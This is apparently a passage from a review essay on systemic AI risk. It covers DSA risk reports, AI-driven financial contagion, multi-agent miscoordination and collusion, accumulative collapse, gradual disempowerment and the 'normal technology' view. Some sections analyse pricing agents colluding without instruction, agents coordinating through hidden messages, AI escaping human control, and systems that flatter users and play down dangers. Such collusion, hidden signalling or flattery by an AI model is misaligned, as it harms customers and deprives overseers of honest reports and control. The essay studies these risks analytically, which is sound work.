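Companies have now published several rounds of risk assessments under the DSA, and these reflect poorly on the broad concept of systemic risk. The European Board for Digital Services (2026), where national regulators work with the Commission, drew on assessments of 25 services for its second annual report. All the companies identified illegal content as a risk. The Board also listed ways in which generative AI adds to risks, such as realistic fake reviews, sexual deepfakes and possible harm to children's mental well-being from chatbots. But it did not judge whether any company complied, recommend any measure as good practice or report how often a risk had caused harm.

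The Board's first report had similar limits. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticises the report as largely a descriptive compilation in which readers cannot match claims to specific sources.

*From First to Second Iteration* (2026), by the European civil-society groups Liberties and EPD, examined seven services' own reports, including those of Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, on risks to elections and public debate. The companies mostly blamed "bad actors", such as foreign propagandists, and said little about how their own recommendation systems and payments to creators might contribute. They listed many countermeasures but gave no baseline figures. If a platform reports that it labelled a million misleading posts, but not how many people believed or shared such posts before and after, outsiders can't tell whether the labels helped.

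The reports are also hard to use. When the latest round came out in late 2026, *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) described them as lengthy and legalistic, and its publisher built an AI search tool to help people read them. The DSA gives some researchers a right to request platform data, which may eventually let them check the companies' claims.

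Enforcement began slowly. In January 2026 the Commission extended its investigation of X to Grok and asked whether X had assessed Grok's risks before launch, according to PPC Land's *Systemic risk* (2026). In May it made its first decision against a company for breaking the risk-assessment rules, finding that the shopping platform Temu had failed to properly assess the risk of illegal products on its site. In November it reached a preliminary view that TikTok had not adequately assessed or reduced the danger that its feed leads people into long runs of videos about sadness, isolation or body image, as Isola explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (2026).

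These cases suggest that regulators can apply a broad definition to particular design choices. They provide less evidence about risks that several services create together, because under Article 34 each company assesses only its own service, much as each developer assesses only its own model under the AI Act's code of practice.

### How a shared model could cause a financial crash

Finance is the easiest place to follow the argument in detail, because economists already know a good deal about how crises spread. In a report for the ESRB's Advisory Scientific Committee, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, begin with five sources of systemic risk that predate AI:

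- **Liquidity mismatch.** A bank promises depositors their money on demand but has lent it out for years, so it cannot pay if everyone asks at once.
- **Common exposure.** Many institutions would lose money from the same event, such as a wave of mortgage defaults.
- **Interconnectedness.** Institutions owe each other money, directly or through others.
- **Lack of substitutes.** Few suppliers provide a critical service.
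- **Leverage.** Institutions invest borrowed money, which magnifies both booms and busts.

A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024 (misdated to July 2025 in the report) illustrates the lack of substitutes. It disabled millions of Windows devices, and each one needed manual repair. The damage was widespread because a great many organisations used the product, and it involved no advanced capability.

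Cecchetti and colleagues then list eleven existing features of AI that could make these sources more dangerous. Most of the features affect several sources, and the table shows one way each feature could do this.

| Feature of AI | One way it could add to systemic risk | Source affected |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to monitor | Nobody notices that a bank's clients depend on the same failing firm | Interconnectedness |
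| Few providers | A cyberattack on one provider stops work at many banks | Lack of substitutes |
| Similar models | Investors buy the same assets and react alike to news | Common exposure |
| Excessive trust | Users follow a tool blindly, then abandon it when they find an error | Liquidity mismatch |
| Speed | Investors sell before anyone can stop the process | Leverage |
| Opacity | A firm hides how much it owes and to whom | Interconnectedness |
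| Malicious use | A fraudster talks many investors into one position and bets against it | Common exposure |
| False output | Many investors act on the same made-up fact | Common exposure |
| Reliance on past data | Models underestimate rare disasters, so institutions take too much risk | Common exposure |
| Untested legal status | A court ruling makes a widely used tool unusable | Lack of substitutes |
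| Inscrutability | A newly discovered flaw leads investors to flee positions based on the tool | Liquidity mismatch |

They add two features that AI might acquire: it could escape human control, or people could come to rely on it so completely that they can no longer do the work themselves.

The executive summary, which began as a draft by Google's NotebookLM, presents the eleven features "in order of importance". But the body of the report ranks them largely by how many of the five sources each one affects, and warns that a feature affecting two sources could be more dangerous than one affecting four. Difficulty of monitoring ranks first because it affects all five.

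Several of these features can combine in a single crash. Suppose ten investment firms each put up €10 million of their own money, borrow €90 million and buy €100 million of the same corporate bonds. They chose these bonds because their AI tools, all built on one model, rated them safe. The model was trained on data from a period when few such bonds defaulted.

Then a large borrower misses a payment. Within seconds all ten tools recommend selling, and buyers who see the rush cut their offers by 5% before the firms have sold much. Each firm now has bonds worth €95 million and still owes €90 million, so its own stake has fallen from €10 million to €5 million. If its lenders let it hold bonds worth no more than ten times its stake, it must sell €45 million of them to get down to €50 million. Together the ten firms must sell €450 million, which pushes the price down again and forces further sales.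 Pension funds that hold the same bonds lose money too, even if they have never used AI. If worried investors then withdraw their money from the firms, the firms must sell still more at whatever price they can get.

Every tool in this story may have given its user sensible advice, because a firm that expects the others to sell is right to sell first. If the firms had used tools that gave different advice, some would have held other assets and could have bought the bonds cheaply, which would have slowed the fall in prices.

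Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, put a similar idea into a formula:

r(φ) = φρβ / λ′(φ)

Here r measures how strongly AI use feeds systemic risk, φ is the share of the market that uses AI, ρ is the correlation between the AI tools' signals, and β is how much the tools' predictions change the prices they are predicting. The denominator, λ′(φ), is the effective impact of trades on prices, which depends on how many traders use AI. If β and λ′ stayed the same, doubling both φ and ρ would quadruple r. If the tools' signals were uncorrelated, r would be zero however many traders used them. The result therefore depends heavily on ρ, which researchers have to measure.

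For now the danger is mostly theoretical. Cecchetti and colleagues report that asset managers use AI mainly to support human decisions and that only a few funds advertise an AI strategy. They add that past "flash crashes", in which automated trading sent prices plunging, did little lasting damage because prices soon recovered. Financial firms would also make similar decisions to some extent without AI, because risk managers learned the same theory from the same textbooks and four suppliers already have more than half the market for financial risk-management systems. AI's effect should therefore be judged by how much more similar it makes those decisions.

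They suggest fairly modest remedies: larger reserves of capital and cash, wider use of the "circuit breakers" that pause trading when prices fall sharply, and faster emergency lending by central banks. They think existing tools will be enough with some refinement. They are less reassuring in their shorter policy note, where they say that dependence on a few providers and similar models may require changes beyond the current framework for supervising banks. Financial supervisors have no direct authority over AI developers, and most of those developers are outside the EU.

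### When AI agents interact

Systems can also cause trouble by responding to each other, even if they have little in common. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, divide the failures of interacting AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of published AI risks, gives short definitions:

- **Miscoordination** happens when agents share a goal but fail to work together. Two delivery robots that both want to avoid a collision might each keep giving way to the other and block a corridor.
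- **Conflict** happens when agents with different but overlapping goals compete harmfully. Rival booking agents might flood a hospital's website with requests in order to get scarce appointments.
- **Collusion** is cooperation that people don't want, such as pricing agents that keep prices high at customers' expense.

Hammond and colleagues also list seven conditions that make these failures more likely. Agents may know different things, be unable to make credible promises or be open to attack through one another. Small changes may spread through a network, or feedback may make it unstable. Competition may favour agents that behave badly, and a group of agents may develop abilities or goals that none of its members has.

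Collusion is the clearest example of why testing one system is not enough. Suppose a regulator tests a petrol station's pricing agent against a rival whose price never changes. The agent undercuts the rival to win customers, and the regulator concludes that it competes properly. Now suppose two agents that passed this test set prices for stations on opposite sides of a road. Each learns that the other matches any price cut within minutes, so a cut loses money without bringing in customers. Both keep their prices high, although nobody told them to.

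According to *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on collusion between language models in simulated markets, Hammond and colleagues treat markets as a standard setting for collusion and warn that agents could coordinate through hidden messages. The paper also describes a proposal by Idowu and colleagues to borrow remedies used against human cartels, such as penalties, audits and leniency for whistleblowers. These remedies would be hard to apply to AI agents, which can change identity easily, and regulators would have to separate harmful collusion from useful cooperation.

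Using different models eases the worry about monoculture because they are less likely to all make the same mistake, but agents built by different companies may also have more trouble understanding each other and coordinating.

### Does the definition cover too much?

Hacker and colleagues apply their criteria to discrimination, made-up facts and environmental damage, and find that all three can count as systemic. A critic could fairly ask which harms would fail the criteria, since nearly every popular technology affects many people and most large harms have some effect that is hard to reverse. Schwarcz's warning against labelling any large failure "systemic" applies here.

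Hacker and colleagues acknowledge that critics have made similar complaints about the DSA, which lists systemic risks but does not define the term. Griffin, for example, argues that turning such broad terms into rules involves political choices, and Palumbo doubts that EU legislators should leave so much discretion to others. Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario expect experts from different fields to identify incompatible sets of risks, with no principled way to choose between them.

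Hacker and colleagues reply that isolated errors do not count as systemic risks, even serious ones like the false accusation against the Norwegian man. They add that lawmakers can define systemic risk broadly while regulating only some of the companies that create it. Lawmakers could set a minimum for computation, test results or company size, and say openly that the limit exists to spare small firms or to save regulators' time, which would be more honest than implying that smaller models cannot endanger society.

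The second answer deals well with the burden on companies. It is less useful to a researcher or regulator deciding which of fifty sources of risk to study first, because that decision requires estimates of probability and damage, which the four criteria do not supply.

The other difficulty is that diversity has a price. Suppose the best hiring tool wrongly rejects 5% of good applicants and every alternative rejects 10%. With 1,000 applicants and ten employers, and assuming that different tools make independent errors, the choice looks like this:

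| Tools in use | Wrongful rejections | People rejected by all ten employers |
|---|---|---|
| Best tool for everybody | 500 | 50 |
| Best tool for five employers, one alternative for five | 750 | 5 |
| Ten different alternatives | 1,000 | effectively 0 |

Complete diversity doubles the number of mistakes. Having five employers use the worse tool achieves most of the benefit, cutting the number of people shut out from 50 to 5 while adding 250 wrongful rejections. But those five employers bear the extra mistakes themselves, so they have little reason to choose that tool.

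Paying for a second supplier may also add less diversity than expected if its model learned from much the same data as the first. Cecchetti and colleagues add that a shift to decentralised, open-source models could reduce dependence on a few companies but leave regulators able to see less of the system.

Supporters of this view don't have to insist that everyone use a different model. Most of what Cecchetti and colleagues recommend would help markets survive simultaneous selling, whatever models the sellers use. A circuit breaker gives people time to check whether the news justifies the panic, and a firm with more of its own money at stake can absorb a loss without selling. Hiring has no ready equivalent, although an employer could have a person review some of the applicants its tool rejected.

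## The view that small harms accumulate until society cannot recover

A pause in trading helps a market only if someone uses the time to check the news and investors believe what the regulator tells them. On the third view, AI could slowly weaken abilities like these until a society can no longer recover from a shock.

This view has two main versions. In one, society becomes fragile and then collapses. In the other, called gradual disempowerment, people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state because AI does the work that institutions used to need people for. This can happen without a collapse, and people may live comfortably throughout. Writers sometimes merge the two versions. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), for example, presents a pathway model that takes its definition from the first version and its chain of events from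 the second.

### The accumulative hypothesis

An existential risk is a danger that humanity will die out or decline beyond recovery. Most writers on existential risk from AI have imagined a single sudden event. In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, a superintelligent AI with the goal of making paperclips takes control of the world's resources to make as many as it can. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls the idea of a sudden catastrophe the decisive hypothesis. She also describes an accumulative hypothesis, in which a series of smaller disruptions gradually weakens society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

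Kasirzadeh aims partly to connect two groups of researchers who rarely work together. Those who study discrimination, surveillance or disinformation usually treat these as social problems, and those who study extinction usually consider them less serious. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak openly about existential risk, told CNN in 2023 that the concerns of the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru were not "existentially serious". If Kasirzadeh is right, enough of the problems Gebru studies could together cause an existential catastrophe.

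The two hypotheses also describe different paths to disaster. Under the decisive hypothesis, a single superintelligent system reaches nearly every part of the world economy, and nothing can slow it down. Under the accumulative hypothesis, many ordinary AI systems each disturb only a few parts of society, but the disturbances make each other worse. Society recovers from some of them, so the decline is uneven, but it gradually becomes less able to correct itself.

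Kasirzadeh illustrates this view with a hypothetical "perfect storm" in 2040. By then, propaganda tailored to each person has made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals have taken over household appliances and linked them into networks that can attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to design pathogens. Democracies as well as dictatorships watch their citizens constantly, so people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth.

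In this scenario, a cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Years of disinformation have divided the public so deeply that governments struggle to restore order, and the turmoil worsens small errors in the AI systems that run hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy at home to help each other, and regional conflicts turn into larger wars.

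The story shows well how one problem can make another harder to solve, but its trigger is less convincing. Kasirzadeh writes that a "modest perturbation" could bring down a weakened society, yet blackouts on three continents would be catastrophic for a healthy society too, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage comes from the earlier erosion. The AI-designed pathogens would be just as dangerous without that erosion, and they fit the capability view better. The scenario also stops at the "potential" for irreversible collapse, leaving open whether the survivors could rebuild.

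### Accumulation and repair

An invented example shows what must be true for small harms to end in collapse. Suppose a regulator wants to protect some social capacity, such as the public's ability to tell true news from false, and approves any AI system that removes no more than 2% of it a year. Twenty companies apply, each with a system that removes 1% a year of whatever is left. Each system is well under the limit, so the regulator approves all twenty. Together they leave 0.99^20, or about 82%, of the capacity after one year, 67% after two and 55% after three, and it falls below half during the fourth.

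The regulator could tighten the test. To keep the combined loss within 2% a year, it would have to limit each of the twenty systems to about 0.1%, and lower that limit again when a twenty-first company applied. Companies would complain that their limit depended on what their rivals did.

So far, nobody in the example has tried to fix anything. In a real society, teachers would change their lessons and newspapers would find new ways to prove that a photograph was genuine. Suppose that at the end of each year society repairs a fixed share of the missing capacity:

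| Share of the gap repaired each year | Capacity after one year | After four years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 45% | falls towards 0 |
| One tenth | 84% | 56% | settles at 38% |
| Half | 91% | 85% | settles at 85% |

Even a little repair keeps the capacity from falling to zero, because more is repaired each year as the gap grows. The capacity settles where a year's repair equals a year's damage. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis therefore requires both that harms accumulate and that the ability to repair fails.

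One crude way to add this to the example is to assume that society repairs half the gap each year while the capacity is at least 60%, and none of it below that, because too few people can still judge the news to teach the rest. With the twenty systems in use, the capacity soon drops to 69% during each year and returns to 85% at the end of it, a cycle that could continue for decades. If a war then removes another 15 percentage points when the capacity is at 69%, it falls to 54% and repair stops. The capacity is 44% a year later and 36% the year after that.

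The same war in a society without the twenty systems would reduce the capacity from 100% to 85%, and repair would raise it to 92.5% by the end of the year. Banning the systems after the war would stop the decline without restoring anything.

During the stable decades, anyone who measured the capacity each year would have seen 85% every time and might have concluded that society had adapted. To see the danger, they would also have needed to know about the 60% threshold. Nobody knows where such thresholds lie in a real society, or whether they exist. Kasirzadeh does not try to estimate them, and she lists early warning signs among the open questions.

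The example is much simpler than reality. The public's ability to judge news has no agreed unit of measurement, and twenty real systems would affect different abilities. Some would do good, such as a tool that helps readers trace a false claim to its source.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Position* (Kulveit et al., 2025), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, sets out the version of this view in which people lose influence without a collapse. It begins with why institutions serve people, which is partly because of laws and elections and partly because institutions need people. A company needs workers and customers, and a government needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. These people can strike, emigrate or refuse an order, so institutions have a reason to treat them well.

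As AI becomes able to do more work at lower cost, competition is enough to make companies replace people, even if nobody plans it. CeSIA's *Systemic Risks*, a chapter in an AI safety textbook, retells Critch and Russell's story about this, "the production web". In the story, companies that wait for human decisions lose business to fully automated ones. The automated companies pursue measures of success that only roughly match human welfare, and they gradually use up resources that people need to survive. By then people depend on these companies too heavily to shut them down.

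A government's incentives change when its sources of income change. Suppose a government gets €70 of every €100 in tax from wages and €5 from AI companies. A general strike would be a disaster for it. Twenty years later, it gets €10 from wages and €80 from AI companies. It can now ignore a strike, but not a threat by a few of those companies to move abroad. The government may still hold elections and pay generous benefits, but it has lost one of its reasons to listen to voters.

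David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, described life in such a country in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. If everyone lived on state payments, people could get ahead only by persuading the government to give their group more, and many would feel forced to become full-time activists. They might also have to compete with virtual beings that seemed more deserving and cost far less to support.

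Culture could change too, as AI produces more of what people read and watch. In the past, an idea that stopped its followers from working or raising children tended to die out with them. If the economy no longer depended on human work, such an idea could last much longer.

Losses in these three areas can reinforce one another. Companies that profit from automation can pay for lobbying, the resulting laws can speed up automation, and AI-made entertainment can lead people to see all this as natural. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI system do what its designers intend isn't enough to stop this process, and add that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

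Later writers disagree about where the spiral begins. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that it begins in culture, where people form the values they use to govern everything else. It treats the damage social media has done to politics and trust as proof that this has already started, but the work it cites dates from 2014, too early to show what recommendation algorithms did over the following decade. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) puts more weight on the many sensible decisions by people and organisations to hand a task to AI. It also links the argument to monoculture, since humanity has been resilient partly because its parts failed in different ways.

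### Which premises can researchers check now?

Researchers can already observe some of the changes this view describes. They can estimate how many jobs AI has replaced, although separating its effect from other causes is difficult. They can also track the share of tax revenue that comes from wages, estimate how much new writing and music AI produces, and record how often officials accept an AI system's advice. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for early signs in people's conversations with a chatbot.

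It is harder to learn whether institutions stop serving people they no longer need. Many rich countries treat pensioners well even though they have stopped working, but this is weak evidence that institutions would keep serving people in a society that didn't depend on human work. Today's pensioners live in societies that still depend on it, where they vote, they paid taxes for decades, and their working children would object if the state abandoned them.

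The view's three boldest premises concern the future and cannot yet be observed. The first is that AI will become better and cheaper than people at nearly everything institutions need. The second is that the losses in the economy, culture and the state will reinforce one another strongly enough to overwhelm any resistance. The third is that people will be unable to reverse those losses.

### Would people really put up with it?

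Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both accounts make people oddly passive. He objects that feedback in these accounts only makes matters worse, whereas real societies also push back. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811–1812, and farm workers later attacked threshing machines. In 2023, American screenwriters went on strike and demanded rules on AI. Many people who now fear for their jobs are skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than the textile workers did.

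Jedlička also points to reactance, in which people who feel that someone is taking away a freedom try to get it back. He doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues predict, because the United States, the EU and China have such different institutions. The EU, for instance, has stronger protections for workers and might absorb job losses better. A forecast of disempowerment can also turn out wrong because it frightens enough people into restricting AI.

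Jedlička's complaint about feedback is slightly unfair to Kasirzadeh, who allows for partial recoveries and attributes the collapse to weakening self-correction. Her storm scenario includes riots and wars, but they only add to the damage, and Jedlička is right that conflict can also change a society's course. Kulveit and colleagues, as Jedlička reads them, instead assume that security forces equipped with AI would keep any revolution in check.

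Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers often achieved little that lasted, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the people it was aimed at. He also concedes that events might follow the gradual scenarios for years before unrest broke out, and that societies that escaped earlier technological traps may simply have been lucky. His argument makes a smooth decline seem less likely, but it does not settle whether resistance would repair institutions or break them. In the invented example, a mass protest could count as repair or be the shock that stops it.

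Tom Davidson, who works on the risk that AI will concentrate power, made a more practical objection in *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* (2025). He argued that a gradual problem can be studied and fixed as it appears, with help from better AI than exists today, while an AI takeover might leave no time to respond. He therefore suggested leaving most of the work on gradual problems until later.

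*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) offers a possible reply, which is that governments attend to visible emergencies and let slow losses continue. If an industry collapses, ministers pay for emergency relief, and nobody asks whether people still have a say in the economy as a whole. The argument rests on an imagined 2049, not on data. Still, climate change, which Kasirzadeh uses as a comparison, shows that governments can notice a gradual problem without fixing it. They have known about climate change for decades, and global emissions kept growing.

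### Would everybody lose power, or only most people?

Davidson's main objection is that gradual disempowerment would leave some people very powerful. Even if human wages disappeared, people would still own companies, land and computers, and AI could invest for them. If AI systems earned wages, governments could tax them. Owners could also choose which culture to pay for. Only a few dozen people run the leading governments and AI companies, and if their AI systems told them truthfully that they were about to lose control, he expects they could agree to stop.

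All of this assumes that AI systems are aligned, meaning roughly that they do what people intend. Davidson guesses that every human losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either a few people taking nearly all power or misaligned AI causing a catastrophe. He spent only a couple of days on the question and called his notes "very rough".

Kulveit replied that owning something is worth little unless a state protects the owner's rights, so people without wages would depend on the state even more. He also thinks consumers do not control culture simply by paying for it, because culture shapes what they want. In his view, leaders often serve their institutions more than they direct them, and governments may build AI systems that are loyal to the institution rather than to whoever is in charge. One of his examples is Britain's tax authority, which still collects revenue in the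 king's name although the king has almost no say in how the country spends it.

The example helps his case less than it seems to. British kings did keep formal authority after losing real power, but they lost that power through open conflict. Parliament's side fought a civil war against Charles I and executed him, and James II later lost his throne. People who wanted power took it from them, which looks more like the seizures of power that worry Davidson than like a slow drift.

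Davidson tried to make the best case for the other side and found it more convincing than he had expected. In his scenario, about twenty AI companies compete to sell systems that flatter their users and play down the long-term dangers. Most people prefer these systems to more truthful ones. Those who remain cautious use AI less, so they control a shrinking share of the economy.

The disagreement also matters less to ordinary citizens than to the two sides, because people who have lost all influence over their government gain little if a few hundred owners still have some. Davidson accepts that most people could lose power through competition even if nobody set out to seize it.

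### Could people get their influence back?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment. People must lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation, and they must lose every realistic means of regaining that influence. Dependence on AI does not by itself meet either condition. For example, a country that lets AI collect its taxes is still in control if it could train human collectors again within a year.

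Nobody has shown that society would be unable to recover. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is much more closely connected and cites COVID-19, which spread from one region and disrupted economies everywhere. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but it does not explain why people could never rebuild, and most economies recovered after the pandemic.

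Supporters of the gradual disempowerment theory have a stronger argument that the harm would be permanent. In the past, people who had lost influence could regain it because their rulers still needed them to work and fight. A government with automated factories and an automated army would not need them for either. On this argument, the point of no return depends heavily on whether people or machines serve in the police and the armed forces, and outsiders can observe at least some of that.

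In April 2026, RAND's *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* proposed a more general measure, based on decisive coalitions. A coalition is decisive if it gets its way whatever everyone else wants. On a nine-member council that decides by majority, any five members can form one, so there are 126 possible groups of five, and every member belongs to many of them. If AI helped the same two members get their way on every question, that pair would replace all 126 groups. RAND treats this as the end state, so researchers could track how close an institution is to it. RAND recommends new tests of whether AI reduces the number of people in decisive coalitions or controls which options reach them.

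### What each account predicts

Kasirzadeh's hypothesis seems hard to refute, because a calm period could mean either that society has adapted or that the triggering event has not yet happened. But if society's ability to correct itself is weakening, it should recover more slowly from ordinary shocks well before any collapse. Researchers could test this by comparing how quickly places with different levels of AI use recover from similar power cuts, cyberattacks or waves of disinformation. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of bodies that would each monitor one sector and share their findings, as financial regulators do.

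| Account | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulative hypothesis | Recovery from similar shocks gets slower as AI use grows, and harm in one sector worsens harm in others | Recovery stays as fast or speeds up |
| Gradual disempowerment | Governments respond less to citizens as taxes on AI profits replace taxes on wages | Citizens keep or regain influence after institutions stop needing their work |
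| Resistance changes the course | Countries diverge, and organised opposition changes how they use AI | Very different countries decline in similar ways despite opposition |
| Power goes to a few people | A small group grows richer and stays in control of its AI systems | Even owners and heads of government can no longer overrule the systems that act for them |

Most of these observations could have other causes. A government might ignore its citizens because of a war or a corrupt party, so researchers would need to compare countries where the source of tax revenue changed at different times. The last two rows of the table are compatible with each other, since opposition could succeed in one country while a few people took over another.

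Kulveit et al. and Davidson would expect to see much the same thing for many years, with most people losing influence and a few gaining it. Their predictions differ only once those few try to overrule their AI systems. By the time it became clear which prediction was right, most people would have little power left to act on it.

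## The view that societies can adapt to AI as they did to earlier technologies

If AI changes society slowly, people may have time to notice the damage and repair it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known case for expecting this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They call AI "normal" in the same sense as electricity and the internet, which both transformed the economy. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that the word does not mean mundane or predictable.

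### Why the effects may take decades

Factories got little measurable productivity gain from electricity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came when owners rearranged whole factories around the production line, gave workers more autonomy and changed how they hired and trained them. Industries had to learn how to do this by experiment.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to follow a similar course because a new method must pass through several stages before it changes the economy. The examples in the table come from Narayanan's slides for the World Bank.

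| Stage | Example | What slows it | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention of a method | Large language models | Computing costs, and researchers who crowd around popular ideas | Benchmarks (standard tests of ability) |
| Application in a product | An AI code editor | Errors that appear only in real use, and knowledge nobody has written down | Trials with professionals doing realistic work |
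| Early adoption | People make simple apps for themselves | Habits and established ways of working | Surveys of how many hours people use it |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Changes to organisations, norms and laws | Output and employment |

Fast progress at the first stage does little to speed up the later ones. An AI system can learn chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because a car that learns from its mistakes on public roads may kill someone.

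The health-records company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. The tool relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it could do well by spotting patients whom doctors were already treating.

Such failures make organisations cautious. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. This is good evidence that new techniques spread slowly, but it doesn't show that they do little harm.

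### What they accept and what they deny

Narayanan and Kapoor share most of other researchers' concerns about systemic risks, including entrenched discrimination, massive job losses in particular occupations, rising inequality, mass surveillance, the decline of the free press and the weakening of democracy. They argue that if AI is a normal technology, these risks matter far more than an AI takeover.

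The Industrial Revolution, which proponents of this view cite as a precedent, crowded workers into cities, where many faced harsh conditions and exploitation. Even if a society adapts over sixty years, the people who live through the first thirty can do badly, so past adaptation is little comfort to anyone whose job is at risk now.

They partly agree with Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis but think these risks are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence. They also object that Kasirzadeh's account still relies heavily on attackers. They worry instead about companies and governments pursuing their interests in the ordinary way, with AI making existing problems worse.

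Proponents of this view deny that AI calls for exceptional measures. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) lists three features of such measures: they restrict people before anyone has demonstrated harm, they burden people who are not responsible for the harm, and they bypass the normal process of government. An emergency decree banning companies from releasing powerful models for public download could have all three. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs.

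They would leave much else to ordinary policy, including safety rules for particular industries, stronger social safety nets and taxes on AI companies to support journalism and the arts. A review in Jotwell, where legal scholars discuss recent work they admire, notes that the argument does not apply to laws on present harms such as deepfakes and labour displacement.

### Resilience or restriction

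Kapoor and Narayanan argue that if governments tried to limit who has dangerous AI, as they have with nuclear weapons, the restrictions would have to become steadily more intrusive to keep working. Nuclear controls work, to some extent, because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, because many organisations know how to build capable models, and the models anybody can download are only months behind the best.

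Proponents of this view also doubt that a model can tell good uses from bad. A criminal trying to steal passwords and a salesperson may both ask it for a persuasive email. Email filters, secure browsers and staff training can stop the theft later, whether a person or a model wrote the message.

Restricting powerful models to a few companies could add to systemic risk, because more products would depend on each one. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to the 2000s, when malicious programs called worms spread widely because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows.

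Kapoor and Narayanan instead propose resilience, which means preparing in advance to limit the damage from whatever goes wrong. They point out that defenders in cybersecurity have long had free tools that find software flaws at a scale no human could match, and that these tools have made software safer overall. The argument works less well for biology, because nobody can protect people exposed to a new pathogen the way a software company can repair millions of computers overnight. For biological risks, Kapoor and Narayanan would intervene earlier, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials.

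The 2026 essay concedes that slow diffusion gives no protection against misuse, because an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. It also concedes that governments are bad at building resilience, which requires laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few companies with one order. The view thus depends on a policy of building resilience, which its proponents say the US government has neglected.

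The historical record is also mixed, as the original essay acknowledges. Self-driving companies with poor safety records have mostly done badly, because crashes are easy to see and to trace to a company. Social media companies faced much less pressure because researchers still dispute how much harm their products do, and most cumulative risks are closer to this second case.

### Has "safety" come to mean too much?

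Strong measures are easier to defend when they promise safety. Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that people who write about AI have stretched the word "safety" a long way. "Concept creep" is the psychologist Nick Haslam's term for the tendency of words about harm to widen in meaning. In the 1970s, for example, "bullying" meant deliberate, repeated aggression by a child against a weaker one. It now also covers a new kind of case, bullying among adults at work, and milder cases, such as unintended or one-off acts.

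Engineers usually call a system safe if it poses no unacceptable risk to human health, property or the environment. Fearnley and Habli find that AI safety has come to include two new kinds of problem, systemic injustice and existential risk, as well as milder harms such as anxiety caused by social media feeds. Existential risk is an odd example of a new problem, because extinction would harm human health and so already fits the engineering definition. Fearnley and Habli make a stronger case when they point out that writers on existential risk also worry about people losing control of their own future, which that definition doesn't cover.

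They see two benefits in the wider meaning. Assessors look at more of a system's effects and may find out how one risk worsens another. Developers also have to be clearer about which harms they mean when they write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

Using "safety" so broadly causes quarrels within the field and may leave the word with very little meaning. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared this to making the US agency for workplace safety responsible for discrimination and layoffs as well. A vague term also helps companies pass off general model improvements as progress on safety.

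Fearnley and Habli do not say whether the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Their argument gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor, who would rather leave many AI risks to regulators of particular industries than treat them all as one emergency. But taking discrimination out of "AI safety" helps only if another regulator has the staff to deal with it.

### Measuring a society's resilience

More time helps a society only if it can use that time to adapt. In the hypothetical example in which twenty AI systems erode the public's ability to judge news, the outcome depended on how much of the damage society repaired each year. Researchers testing the fourth view would therefore want to measure how well society recovers as well as how fast AI changes.

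Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, propose a way to begin. They adapt methods that researchers use to judge how well a community could withstand a natural disaster, and sort the measurements into three parts:

| Part | Meaning | Example for cyberattacks | Example for chemical or biological attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Background conditions that expose a society to harm | Dependence on digital services | Poor public health, dense population |
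| Coping capacity | Means of responding and recovering straight after a shock | Available security specialists, speed of installing software fixes | Emergency plans, stocks of medicine |
| Adaptive capacity | Measures that reduce the risk over the longer term | Training of future specialists, security standards | Screening of orders for synthetic DNA |

An AI developer could use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs in a given country, and a government could use them to decide where to spend money.

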